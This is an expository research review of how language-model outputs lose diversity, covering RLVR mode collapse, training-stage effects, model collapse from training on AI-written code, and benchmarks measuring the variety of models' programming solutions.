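Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards correct answers rather than popular ones. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes several attempts at the same task and an automatic check scores each one. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This is payoff bias, but only for what the check measures. If a program's tests run in a single process, a dictionary cache and a Redis cache can both pass, and the tests don't show which would work across several processes.

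A rare technique is at a disadvantage even when it is correct. Suppose the model gets a common technique right in nine attempts out of ten, but a rare one in only six, because the training code has fewer examples of it. Attempts with the common technique beat the average score of their group more often, so the model shifts towards it. The rare technique then makes up an even smaller share of the model's answers than it did of the training code.

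Equal reliability does not protect the rarer method either. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model that chooses among whole outcomes. In their equation, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities, p(A) and p(B), changes at the rate

p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Two correct methods have the same a, but the more common one has the larger p and so gains faster. Say the model uses method A in 50 percent of its attempts and method B in 20 percent, both always correct, and the other 30 percent fail. Following the equation until failures have dropped to 1 percent leaves A with 90 percent and B with 9. Accuracy has risen from 70 to 99 percent, while the method that was always right has lost more than half its share.

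Once every attempt at a task passes, the model stops learning from that task, because all the attempts earn the same reward and none is above or below average (*Reasoning Arena*, 2026). If training has pushed B down to 9 percent by then, further training on that task can't bring it back up. Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse onto one outcome as inevitable, but in their equation the drift between equally good methods continues only while some attempts fail.

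Removing wrong answers also makes a model's output less varied, but losing them does no harm. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore measures variety only among successful answers, as an effective number of distinct methods. In the example above, this number falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. Experiments show the same kind of loss in real models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a model trained on a graph-colouring puzzle with six valid answers became more accurate, but its correct answers concentrated on one of the six. The paper reports large losses of this kind in open models of three sizes.

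How much training narrows a model's answers depends on the task. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared correct answers from one model before and after GRPO. One diversity score fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on school-level word problems, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems. A model can lose a method by never starting on it, or by starting and making a mistake later. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) separates these cases with a number puzzle for which a program can list every solution, grouped by first step. A programmer who names the method in the prompt can get a coding assistant past a missing first step but can't prevent its later mistakes.

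### Which stage loses the variety?

Researchers in 2026 disagree about where most of the narrowing happens. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) say that earlier researchers most consistently identify post-training as the main cause. They use base models as their baseline for variety. Others argue that the sameness is already present in the base model.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, whose developers publish a version after each training stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

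| Version | Source of example answers | After examples | After preference training | After RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | two reasoning models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | several models | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Both full recipes ended with about the same amount of variety but lost it at different stages. The Think version lost most of it when it learned from only two teacher models. The Instruct version started from Think's narrowed model. Training on examples from more sources restored part of its variety, but preference training then removed much of it again. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to RLVR and kept almost all of their variety, although rewards for passing code tests narrowed them more than other rewards did. They also performed much worse, solving 50 to 61 percent of the school-level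 word problems on the first attempt, against 93 percent for Think.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which Karouzos and colleagues separated out on six tasks with checkable answers. When they looked only at correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on instruction-following and 57 to 64 percent on mathematics. The share was lower on code. Turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore the variety in any task category, and it cut accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points on the hardest tasks. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the trained model itself and that users can't undo it by changing the answering mode.

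Liu instead found that most of the loss came from preference training. In one open series of models, the proportion of questions that always drew the same answer rose from zero in the base model to 1.5 percent after the example stage and 4.0 percent after preference training. For Tülu 3, another open model, the final figure was only 0.5 percent, so the training recipe matters a great deal. Liu's main measure groups answers by shared word pairs, so it counts a model that rephrases one idea as varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that wording often stayed varied while the meaning narrowed, which may explain why Liu measured so little loss at the example stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which estimates how many continuations are plausible at each step, also found a loss after the example stage. Two methods of preference training lowered its estimate from 2.35 to 2.17 and 2.19.

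### Sameness already in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether fine-tuning on examples creates preferred answers or brings out existing ones. They fine-tuned a base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the test topics of time, hope, doubt, language and nostalgia. When asked for metaphors about those topics, the model clearly favoured certain ones for most topics, although none of these were in the examples.

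They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic. When the extra metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was only 1 to 12 percent. One copy of a deliberately odd food metaphor did not take hold, and in the one topic they tested further, it took five to seven copies. A single extra example strengthened an answer roughly in proportion to how common that answer already was.

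The base models also became repetitive without further training. When Fortier and colleagues began the text with a cheerful assistant's reply, "Sure! Happy to help," 87 percent of one base model's metaphors for time compared it to a river. Its metaphors were much more varied after a plain request. If code behaves the same way, a few examples that use a little-known library would do little to make that library a default. But metaphors are a narrow test, and there were far fewer injected examples than a commercial training set would contain.

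Samanta and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 tasks that asked for a random choice, such as a dice roll. After the example stage, all 100 openings led to nearly the same distribution of answers, which closely matched the one that one of the openings had already produced in the base model. Preference training and reinforcement learning then concentrated the answers on the most common ones in that distribution. In this account, the base model contains many possible defaults and the example stage selects one of them.

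### The census of 105 models

Parikh tested how far models from different developers share their defaults. He gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," eight times each. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of all replies. Oak made up 95 percent of the replies for trees, and hammer made up 95 percent for tools. When asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

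People's answers are more varied than the models'. In 20 categories for which psychologists had recorded American students' first answers, the top answer made up 69 percent of the models' replies on average, compared with 36 percent of the students'. The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the difference is large and appeared in 18 of the 20 categories.

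The winning answer was usually not the most frequent word. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot," but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had drawn from their pool of answers in proportion to general word frequency, the winning answer's average share would have been 12 percent instead of 63. This is consistent with the account of pre-training as unbiased copying, because a word's overall frequency differs from how often people give it as an example of a vegetable. Counting a library's appearances in public code is therefore a rough way to predict an assistant's default.

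The census also provides evidence on the dispute about training stages, because Parikh ran the same requests on open models that publish their intermediate versions. The largest with a full set was Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters. Its base model matched the most common answer of the 105 models 23 percent of the time. That share rose to 54 percent after the example stage and then stayed at 57 or 58 percent. Part of the jump reflects the model learning to answer a question at all, so Parikh also examined the probabilities of each category's leading answers, about six on average. The base models already ranked the overall winner first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. The example stage did not raise that figure, though in the 32-billion-parameter model it moved more probability to the winner.

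These experiments suggest that pre-training largely determines which answer a model gives most often, while post-training largely determines how often the model gives it. In some cases, post-training also changes the top answer. The base version of Olmo 3.1 never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after the example stage it was the top answer, at 14 percent. Reinforcement learning later cut its share to 2 percent.

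Different developers' models may nonetheless be growing apart in other respects. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen open models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content, wording and format. Newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but differed more from one another on 14 of 21. The usual measure, a single score for how close two texts are in meaning, showed the models converging, while a sentence-by-sentence comparison showed the opposite. The single score also agreed less well with human judgements of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues and Fortier and colleagues relied mainly on whole-answer scores, so the size of the effects they found is less certain than the direction. The census avoids this problem by counting exact matches, but it covers only one-word choices.

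Two DeepSeek models in the census show how much developers can change a model's answers after pre-training. Both descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2, which had further training, did so in only 7. V3.2's answers were also much less common among the other models. When Parikh set the temperature to 0, the gap between the two shrank by about two thirds. The further training had mostly made V3.2 more likely to give answers other than its most likely one, and had changed its most likely answers much less.

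## What happens when models train on code written by earlier models

Programmers publish code written by AI assistants in public repositories, which AI developers then collect to train new models. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, warn that this amounts to self-training on the scale of whole code archives. A model's answers are often less varied than the code it learned from. If the next model trains on those answers, variety can shrink again, at a speed that depends partly on how much new public code comes from assistants.

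### How much public code assistants write

Some of the highest recent figures count pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept or refuse. GitHub, the largest host of public code, found that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of them in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That count may include private projects, which outsiders can't collect as training data. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) covered only public pull requests and counted those on which an agent had left a visible mark, such as a signature. It found these marks on 30.1 percent of the pull requests opened in October across 32 programming languages, and on 17.8 percent of a sample of the 1,990 newest ones at the end of November.

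Counts based on the traces agents leave are lower bounds because many agents work under the programmer's own name. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace and found 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching for the agent's own account, as most earlier studies did, found only 3.3 percent of them.

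The share also depends on the kind of project. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software relies on most. Their contributors declared AI involvement in 0.48 percent of commits in August 2025 and 5.32 percent in July 2026. In *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues examined about 12,800 GitHub projects created after August 2025 and found signs of coding agents in 72 to 76 percent of them, compared with 26 to 33 percent of older projects. An assistant's defaults also matter most in new projects.

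Another method estimates AI use from the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) had one language model describe human-written Python functions in English and a second model write new functions from the descriptions. They trained a classifier to tell the human and AI versions apart and applied it to 31 million functions from GitHub. It attributed 30.1 percent of American contributors' functions to AI by December 2024, before most current agents existed. Such detectors can fail badly on other code. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran existing detectors on eight well-known repositories and found that the share of apparently AI-written code fell between 2021 and 2025. Assistants were spreading throughout that period, so detector error is a likelier explanation than a real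 decline.

None of these figures measures how much of a training set AI wrote. A mark shows that an agent took part, but the agent may not have written every line, and training sets also contain decades of older code.

### A toy model of the loop

The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose again that half of all new code comes from an assistant with a conformity exponent of 2 and the other half from programmers who copy without bias. If a variant has a share x of the existing code, its share of the new code is

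x′ = ½x + ½ · x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

Developers then train the next model only on the new code, which programmers also copy from. A variant that starts at 70 percent rises to about 77 percent in the first round, 85 in the second and 91 in the third, and keeps rising towards 100.

Without retraining, a model that had learned the original 70 percent would keep using the variant in 84.5 percent of its answers, and the variant's share of new code would level off at that figure.

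The toy model leaves out most of what could limit the common variant's spread. Programmers reject suggestions, tests fail where the variant doesn't work, and people invent solutions that no model has seen. If even 5 percent of new code in every round uses the rarer variant because nothing else passes the tests, the common one levels off at about 89 percent. The model also treats all projects as alike.

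### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse is the loss of quality and of rare cases when models train on the output of earlier models. It can happen even if no step favours the majority, because chance alone can remove a rare variant. If a variant has a share q of a model's output and developers collect n programs from that model, the probability that none of the programs uses the variant is

(1 − q)^n

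If 0.1 percent of programs use a variant, a random sample of 1,000 programs has about a 37 percent chance of missing it. When that happens, a new model trained only on the sample has no example of the variant to learn from. If the variant survives, its share may still change by chance, for example if it appears three times instead of once, and the next round starts from the new share. Even if every model reproduces the shares in its training data perfectly, the variant has a 73 percent chance of being gone after five rounds and an 84 percent chance after ten.

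A variant found in 0.1 percent of programs is almost never missing from a sample of 10,000. Real training sets are far larger, so chance alone is likely to eliminate only extremely rare variants. But if a model produces the variant at a tenth of its true rate, the probability that it is missing from 1,000 programs rises from 37 to 90 percent, and a top-p cut-off can remove it completely.

Research on the problem grew quickly after Shumailov and colleagues published a study in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed significantly. Shumailov and colleagues described the defects as irreversible.

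### Replacing the old data or adding to it

*Position* (2025) criticizes many prominent studies as unrealistic because they delete all the data after each round and train the next model only on its predecessor's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the original human data, added each generation's output to it, and found that this avoided collapse. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports that other researchers avoided collapse in image-generating models by including enough human data in every round.

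Dohmatob and colleagues replied that even small amounts of synthetic data do harm. According to *Context Collapse*, they proved that a share as low as 0.1 percent can stop a model from getting better at generalising to new cases. An August 2026 survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, similarly argues that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion can cause it.

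The two sides partly use different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider training successful if errors stay bounded over many generations. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model keeps improving as it gets more data. A model whose errors stopped growing but didn't shrink with more data would meet only the first standard.

Neither standard shows whether a rare programming technique survives. Suppose a technique makes up 0.1 percent of the original code, no model writes it, and each round adds as much synthetic code as there was original code. Its share falls to 0.05 percent after one round and 0.01 percent after nine. The examples still exist, so a developer could find them and give them more weight, but they would appear less and less often in ordinary training.

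Accumulation also slows the drift in the toy model but doesn't stop it. If each round adds as much code as existed at the start, and both the assistant and the programmers learn from everything written so far, the variant that started at 70 percent reaches about 78 percent of all code after three rounds instead of 91 percent. It keeps rising because it makes up a larger share of each new batch than of the existing code.

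### Experiments with code

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) adapted Shumailov and colleagues' method to code. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on 50,000 Python samples, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for ten generations. They then used the original model to measure the perplexity of each generation's code, meaning how unexpected the code was to that model. Average perplexity rose with each generation, and the spread widened. This is evidence of decline, but not of convergence on common patterns, which would normally lower perplexity.

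Song and colleagues measured whether the code still worked. They trained four models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters over five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs and the researchers selected 5,000 of them to train it further. One version had no filter. Another used fixed rules, such as whether the code compiled or was too repetitive. In a third, the model scored its own programs and the researchers kept the top-scoring quarter. The table gives the percentage of problems in HumanEval+, a standard programming test, that each model solved in a single attempt. It shows the best-performing version of each kind of filter.

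| Model | Before | No filter | Fixed rule | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting point. On a second test, MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter. Filtering by the model's own scores gave good results on HumanEval+, but the selected programs were poor. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 percent of the programs the model chose ran without error, about the same as the 33 percent without a filter. With the compile check, 90 percent did. Song and colleagues prove that if a model gives all its own output the same score, selecting by that score is equivalent to not filtering.

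The experiment is close to a worst case because it used small models and no new human code, and because a program can compile and still give wrong answers. Commercial developers can run tests on synthetic code and combine it with human code, so these results don't predict a similar decline in their models.

Tests would not necessarily preserve variety, however, because filtering by tests, like reinforcement learning, favours the method that a model writes more reliably. Song and colleagues' formula for filtered training multiplies each program's probability by its chance of acceptance and rescales the results. In the earlier example, the common method succeeds nine times in ten and the rare one six times in ten. If the model uses the rare method in 10 percent of its programs, that method makes up 6.9 percent of the training data after one round of filtering. If the pass rates stay the same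 and each new model reproduces its data exactly, the share falls to 1.4 percent after five rounds.

The filters on real public code are also uneven. Amplifying examined 268 agent-written pull requests that organisations or projects with at least ten stars had accepted in the summer of 2026. In 56 percent of cases, nobody other than the author had reviewed the change. About 47.5 percent of accepted changes by Claude Code touched a test file, compared with 69.2 percent for Codex.

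### How small preferences accumulate

Conformist copying strengthens whichever variant is already the most common. Under iterated learning, a theory from research on how languages change, a different variant can become the most common. Each learner sees a limited number of examples, combines them with its own prior expectations, and produces the examples for the next learner. As the chain continues, the output comes to reflect the learners' shared expectations more than the original data.

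Suppose a learner expects 80 percent of caches to use Redis and gives that expectation as much weight as the examples it sees. If Redis appears in 30 percent of the first examples, the learner's estimate is 55 percent, halfway between the two. The next learner, trained on the first one's output, estimates about 68 percent, the one after that 74, and later estimates approach 80. Redis began as the minority choice, so a learner that disproportionately copied the majority would have reduced its share. More examples per learner slow this shift but don't change the endpoint.

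*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to language models that generate training examples for their successors, and reports experiments with several models that support its predictions. For code, the theory implies that retraining could spread a solution because models favour it, even if most programmers preferred another.

Repeated use can amplify a model's biases without any retraining. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps in which a model rewrote the text from the previous step. The final texts often differed significantly from those after a single step, in properties such as length, difficulty and toxicity. The texts moved more strongly towards particular outcomes when the instructions were open-ended, such as "take inspiration from" the text, than when the model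 only had to rephrase it. The study did not test code, but a similar chain forms in software projects when agents repeatedly edit files that earlier agents wrote, and a vague request leaves more room for an agent's biases to affect the result.

### Fewer public answers about new tools

New human examples can counteract all of these effects, but one important source of them is shrinking. Model developers have trained on public sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers post problems and other people answer them, but the number of new questions there has fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) similarly argues that in open-source projects, AI use appears to replace direct contact between users and the people who produce the knowledge.

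An established library keeps its thousands of archived answers, while one released this year may collect very few. When a programmer and an assistant solve a problem with the new library in a private conversation, the solution never becomes public, so other programmers may have to solve the same problem again and later models may not learn the solution. A company that trains on its users' conversations can recover some of this knowledge, but only for its own models.

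New libraries may be at less of a disadvantage than they were with earlier assistants. An agent can read a new library's documentation and source code, try a function and correct its mistakes when a test fails. But a model that has seen few examples of a library is less likely to suggest it in the first place. Official documentation also tends to cover intended uses better than the unusual failures that people ask about.

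### When individual savings add up to a loss

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model the loop as a social dilemma in which each person gains by using AI, but everyone's use makes it worse. People work in pairs. Each can do the work by hand at a cost c_h, use AI at a lower cost c_a, or do nothing. Work by hand brings each partner a benefit of b/2. AI work brings each partner a/2, and its value falls as more people use it:

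a = b − m x

where x is the proportion of people using AI and m is the severity of collapse. People switch to whatever pays better.

In one of the paper's examples, b is 4.5, c_h is 2 and c_a is 1.5. Without AI, everyone works by hand and gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. With mild collapse (m = 0.4), everyone switches to AI and gets 2.6. With severe collapse (m = 2), the first users gain because they save effort while quality is still high. More people switch until half the population uses AI, at which point the lost value of AI work cancels out the saved effort. Everyone then gets 2.25, less than the 2.5 they got without AI.

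Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls when collapse is strong enough to leave such a mixture of AI users and people working by hand. People who still work by hand put in as much effort as before but receive worse work from some of their partners. AI users do no better, because otherwise more people would switch to AI. For tasks that nobody would do without AI, such as their software example of automatic code documentation, AI helps even under strong collapse. In a further version of the model, people who rely on AI for routine work also use it, out of habit, where it lowers welfare.

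Writing the code itself is closer to the first kind of task, since people did it before assistants existed and much of that code is public. Whether the loss would follow depends on the model's central assumptions that AI work is never worth more than human work and that its value falls with use. Recent experience does not show such a fall. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI is advancing faster because it helps to build its successors. But average performance could improve while rarer techniques are lost, and Baumann and colleagues' single measure of quality would not show that loss.

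## Tests of how varied models' solutions to one problem are

To measure how varied a model's solutions are, researchers can ask it to solve the same programming problem many times, run every answer against the problem's tests, and compare the correct answers with correct programs that people wrote. The human programs usually come from online contests because many people submit solutions to the same task. Researchers exclude wrong answers because they would add unwanted variety.

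These tests compare one model's solutions with those of many programmers. They show the variety that could be lost if many people who would have solved the problem separately all gave it to the same model. They don't show that a model is less inventive than a person, because a single programmer would rarely solve a problem in ten different ways.

### The Vendi score

To measure the spread of a set of programs, researchers first need a number for how similar any two of them are. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, turns those numbers into an effective number of distinct items. The similarities go into a square table with one row and one column per program, and every entry is divided by the number of programs. The table's eigenvalues, written λ, then show how its total splits into independent patterns. They add up to 1, and the score is

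e^(−Σ λ ln λ)

If two of three programs use the same algorithm (similarity 1) and the third has nothing in common with them (similarity 0), the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. Three identical programs would score 1, and three completely different ones would score 3. A rare method raises the score only slightly. If 90 of 100 programs use one algorithm and 10 use another, the score is 1.38.

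Real programs are usually partly alike, which makes the Vendi score harder to interpret. If 25 programs all have a similarity of 0.7 to one another, the score is 4.6, although the set contains no separate groups. For 50 such programs, the score is 5.8. A Vendi score based on graded similarities therefore does not count algorithms, and a fair comparison needs sets of equal size.

### Narrower answers and better code

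In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) define generative monoculture as model output that is less varied than the human data for the same task. Their code test used 100 of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, they took 20 correct human solutions in Python and generated enough programs with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to have at least 20 correct ones from each model.

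Another model, GPT-3.5, labelled the algorithms in every program from a fixed list that included sorting, recursion and dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones). Wu and colleagues scored the similarity of two programs by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number of different labels across both. For example, a program labelled "sorting" and "recursion" and one labelled only "recursion" would score 0.5. On most problems, the models' solutions had very similar labels, and the human solutions varied more. A plagiarism detector also found heavy overlap among the models' programs and none among the human ones.

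GPT-4's solutions were less varied than the human ones, but they were correct more than twice as often, and the correct ones generally ran faster and used less memory. Claude 3 Sonnet's solutions also varied little, but they were much less accurate than GPT-4's and less efficient than the human code. So a narrow range of solutions can consist of good methods or mediocre ones.

Wu and colleagues also concluded that preference training reduces variety the most, but their evidence came from book reviews. They could not repeat the comparison for code because the open models they tried failed to solve the problems.

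In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) tried to count algorithms by having a small language model decide whether two programs used the same approach, then grouping the programs accordingly. Among 25 correct solutions to a beginner's problem from the contest site AtCoder, people used about three algorithms on average and the models about two. GPT-4o solved the most problems but was among the least varied, with an effective number of 1.22 algorithms, compared with 2.08 for people.

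Their results suggest that post-training does not always make a model's answers less varied. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced the variety of one DeepSeek model's answers to the beginner's problems but increased it on the harder ones. However, the comparisons on the harder problems are based on far fewer correct answers.

The judge was also unreliable. For a problem asking how many three-digit passwords someone could make from the digits 1 to N, it rated a program that computed N × N × N as similar to one that listed every password and counted them. When Lee and colleagues asked graduate students to check the judge's decisions, the students agreed only weakly with one another about pairs of programs whose text differed a lot. For example, some considered two standard ways of exploring a network to be the same method and others did not.

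### A test of 24 models

Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, ran a much larger test in October 2026, asking 24 models to solve 1,000 contest problems in C++, 50 times each. They compared the programs using an embedding model, which converts each program into a list of numbers so that similar programs get similar lists. They trained this model on judgements by three commercial language models about whether pairs of solutions used different algorithms.

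The human solutions had an average Vendi score of 14.27. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, even though the comparison included about 43 of its correct solutions per problem and only about 27 human ones. When Jangra and Muresan compared sets of equal size, the human solutions scored 13.29 and the model's scored 4.18, about 31 percent of the human score.

The human score may be too high. The data contained a median of 185 correct C++ solutions per problem, and Jangra and Muresan do not explain how they chose the human set of about 27 from these. Elsewhere in the study, they picked solutions that differed from one another to find pairs with different algorithms. If that selection also affected the human set, the comparison exaggerates how varied ordinary submissions are.

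The embedding model is also an imperfect measure of whether two solutions use the same algorithm. On 700 pairs that six commercial models had rated, it scored a pair with different algorithms as less similar than a pair with the same one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its scores could partly reflect style, which differs between contestants. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 ways of turning embeddings into a measure of variety, including the Vendi score, and found that they can give substantially different results on the same data.

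These problems may explain why the human score is 14 here, while Lee and colleagues counted only two or three algorithms per problem. The size of the gap between people and models is therefore uncertain. Its direction is better supported, because human solutions were also more varied on a separate measure in *DivAlgo* that does not use embeddings. For each problem, Jangra and Muresan chose two human solutions as references, had a language model label their methods, and checked whether ten other solutions included both methods. When the references took different general approaches, ten ordinary solutions from Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest open models in the test, covered both on 28 percent of the problems it could solve. Ten human solutions covered both on 70 percent. This measure has its own bias towards people, because the references are human and a good method that only a model used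 is not counted.

The choice of models and tasks also limits the result. Only two of the 24 models were closed and commercial, and some of the open models, such as Code Llama, date from 2023. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic served as judges but did not write solutions. Contest problems are short and exactly specified, and their tests check only the output and the running time. In an ordinary project, programmers have other reasons to prefer one solution, such as which libraries are already installed or what colleagues can maintain.

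### Models prefer what people prefer

The models in *DivAlgo* tended to choose the approach that was more popular with people. Across problems, the correlation between how often people and models used one of the two reference approaches was 0.695. Unbiased copying would also produce a strong correlation, so this result does not show that models have a conformist bias. The low variety of the models' answers is consistent with such a bias but does not measure it.

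If different models tended to produce different solutions, programmers who used different assistants would still write varied code. Jangra and Muresan tested this by pooling the solutions of all 24 models. At equal sample sizes, the pool scored 6.69, compared with 4.32 for the most varied single model and about 13 for people. Pooling models increased variety much less than changing the prompt for one model did. Lee and colleagues had found a similar pattern with three models. Pooling their answers raised the effective number of algorithms from 1.72 to 1.92 on introductory Codeforces problems and hardly changed it on AtCoder ones.

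In systems that must not fail, engineers sometimes run two separately written programs together so that one can still work when the other fails. If each fails on 1 percent of inputs and the failures are unrelated, both fail together on only 0.01 percent. If they fail on the same inputs, the second program adds nothing. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested such pairs using programs from 14 models in four programming languages. Pairing programs from different sources could improve reliability, but the gain depended on the task, language and settings, and the programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. The study covered only three small problems, but it measured shared failures, which a similarity score misses because two programs can look different and contain the same mistake.

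### Asking for a different solution

The low scores come from asking the same question repeatedly. Jangra and Muresan also tried three ways to get more variety. The first was raising the temperature, and the second was verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one at random. For code, Jangra and Muresan asked for five solutions per reply and made the request ten times.

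The third method was iterative generation. After the model solved a problem, the researchers included its solution in the next prompt and told it to use a fundamentally different algorithm. They continued until the model had written five solutions, and repeated the process ten times. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B. The scores are based on equal numbers of human and model solutions, and the human score was between 13.0 and 13.3 in every row.

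| Method | Correct answers | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 0.2 | 76.9% | 3.42 |
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 0.8 | 76.8% | 4.14 |
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 1.2 | 76.4% | 4.58 |
| Verbalized sampling | 73.0% | 7.45 |
| Iterative generation | 74.2% | 8.83 |

Temperature made little difference, while iterative generation more than doubled the score and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. On the 412 problems for which both people and the model had at least 25 correct solutions, the model with iterative generation reached 70.5 percent of the human score at equal sample size. The two weaker models gained less. Gemma 4 E4B's score rose from 4.23 to 6.18 with almost no loss of accuracy. Phi-4's rose only from 3.22 to 4.16, and its share of correct answers fell from 31 to 24 percent.

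The probabilities may not be why verbalized sampling works. On questions outside programming, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for many answers at once. A model that writes several solutions in one response can avoid repeating earlier ones, which it can't do across separate requests.

Jangra and Muresan also asked models for a specific approach, such as a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best-looking next step. They first worked out which of the two reference approaches each model used by default. Asking for the default approach changed little, since models already used it in 91.5 percent of their solutions. Asking for the other one raised its use from 15.4 to 34.7 percent.

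They conclude that the models learned the missing approaches in training but give them such a low probability in response to an ordinary request that these approaches seldom appear. Someone who sends one request and accepts the answer would usually never see them, but would often see one after asking for a fundamentally different solution, even without knowing what the alternative is called. Karouzos and colleagues could not restore a model's variety by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, but a different request does restore some of it.

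Part of the gap may still exist because the models don't know some approaches. Even when the prompt named the less usual approach, about two thirds of the solutions used something else. The study also counts only correct programs, so an approach that a model knows but usually gets wrong looks the same as one it never learned. Small differences in approach were especially hard to draw out. When the two human reference solutions differed only in data structure (how the program organises its data in memory), ten solutions from iterative generation covered both on 23 percent of problems, compared with 80 percent for ten human solutions.

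### Irrelevant details that change the algorithm

A real request to a coding assistant comes with a project name, existing files and standing instructions. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) tested whether such details affect which algorithm a model uses. They ran 46,535 experiments on 11 tasks with 15 model configurations, adding one short cue to each prompt without changing the task. A program then classified the algorithm in each answer from the structure of the code.

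Cues about the purpose of the code had large effects. When the task was to visit every item in a tree of data, 89 percent of the programs used recursion (a function that calls itself) if the prompt included a cue for readable code, and none did if the cue was that memory was scarce. That is sensible, but the effect was riskier for programs that calculate the value of a written formula. Python's built-in eval function appeared in 70 percent of these programs when the prompt described the project as a prototype, compared with 6 percent when it described a job interview. Eval runs any text as code, which can be dangerous if the text comes from a stranger.

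Cues irrelevant to the task, such as team names and colour themes, also affected which algorithm a model chose. Changing them shifted an algorithm's share of answers by 26 percentage points on average, but the median shift was zero, so the effect was large in some combinations of model and task and absent in at least half. The average probably includes some noise, because Narula and colleagues usually ran each combination only five times, so one different answer moves a share by 20 points. Even at a temperature of 0, identical prompts gave more than one algorithm in 16.5 percent of cases. Noise does not easily explain the shifts of 40 to 90 points.

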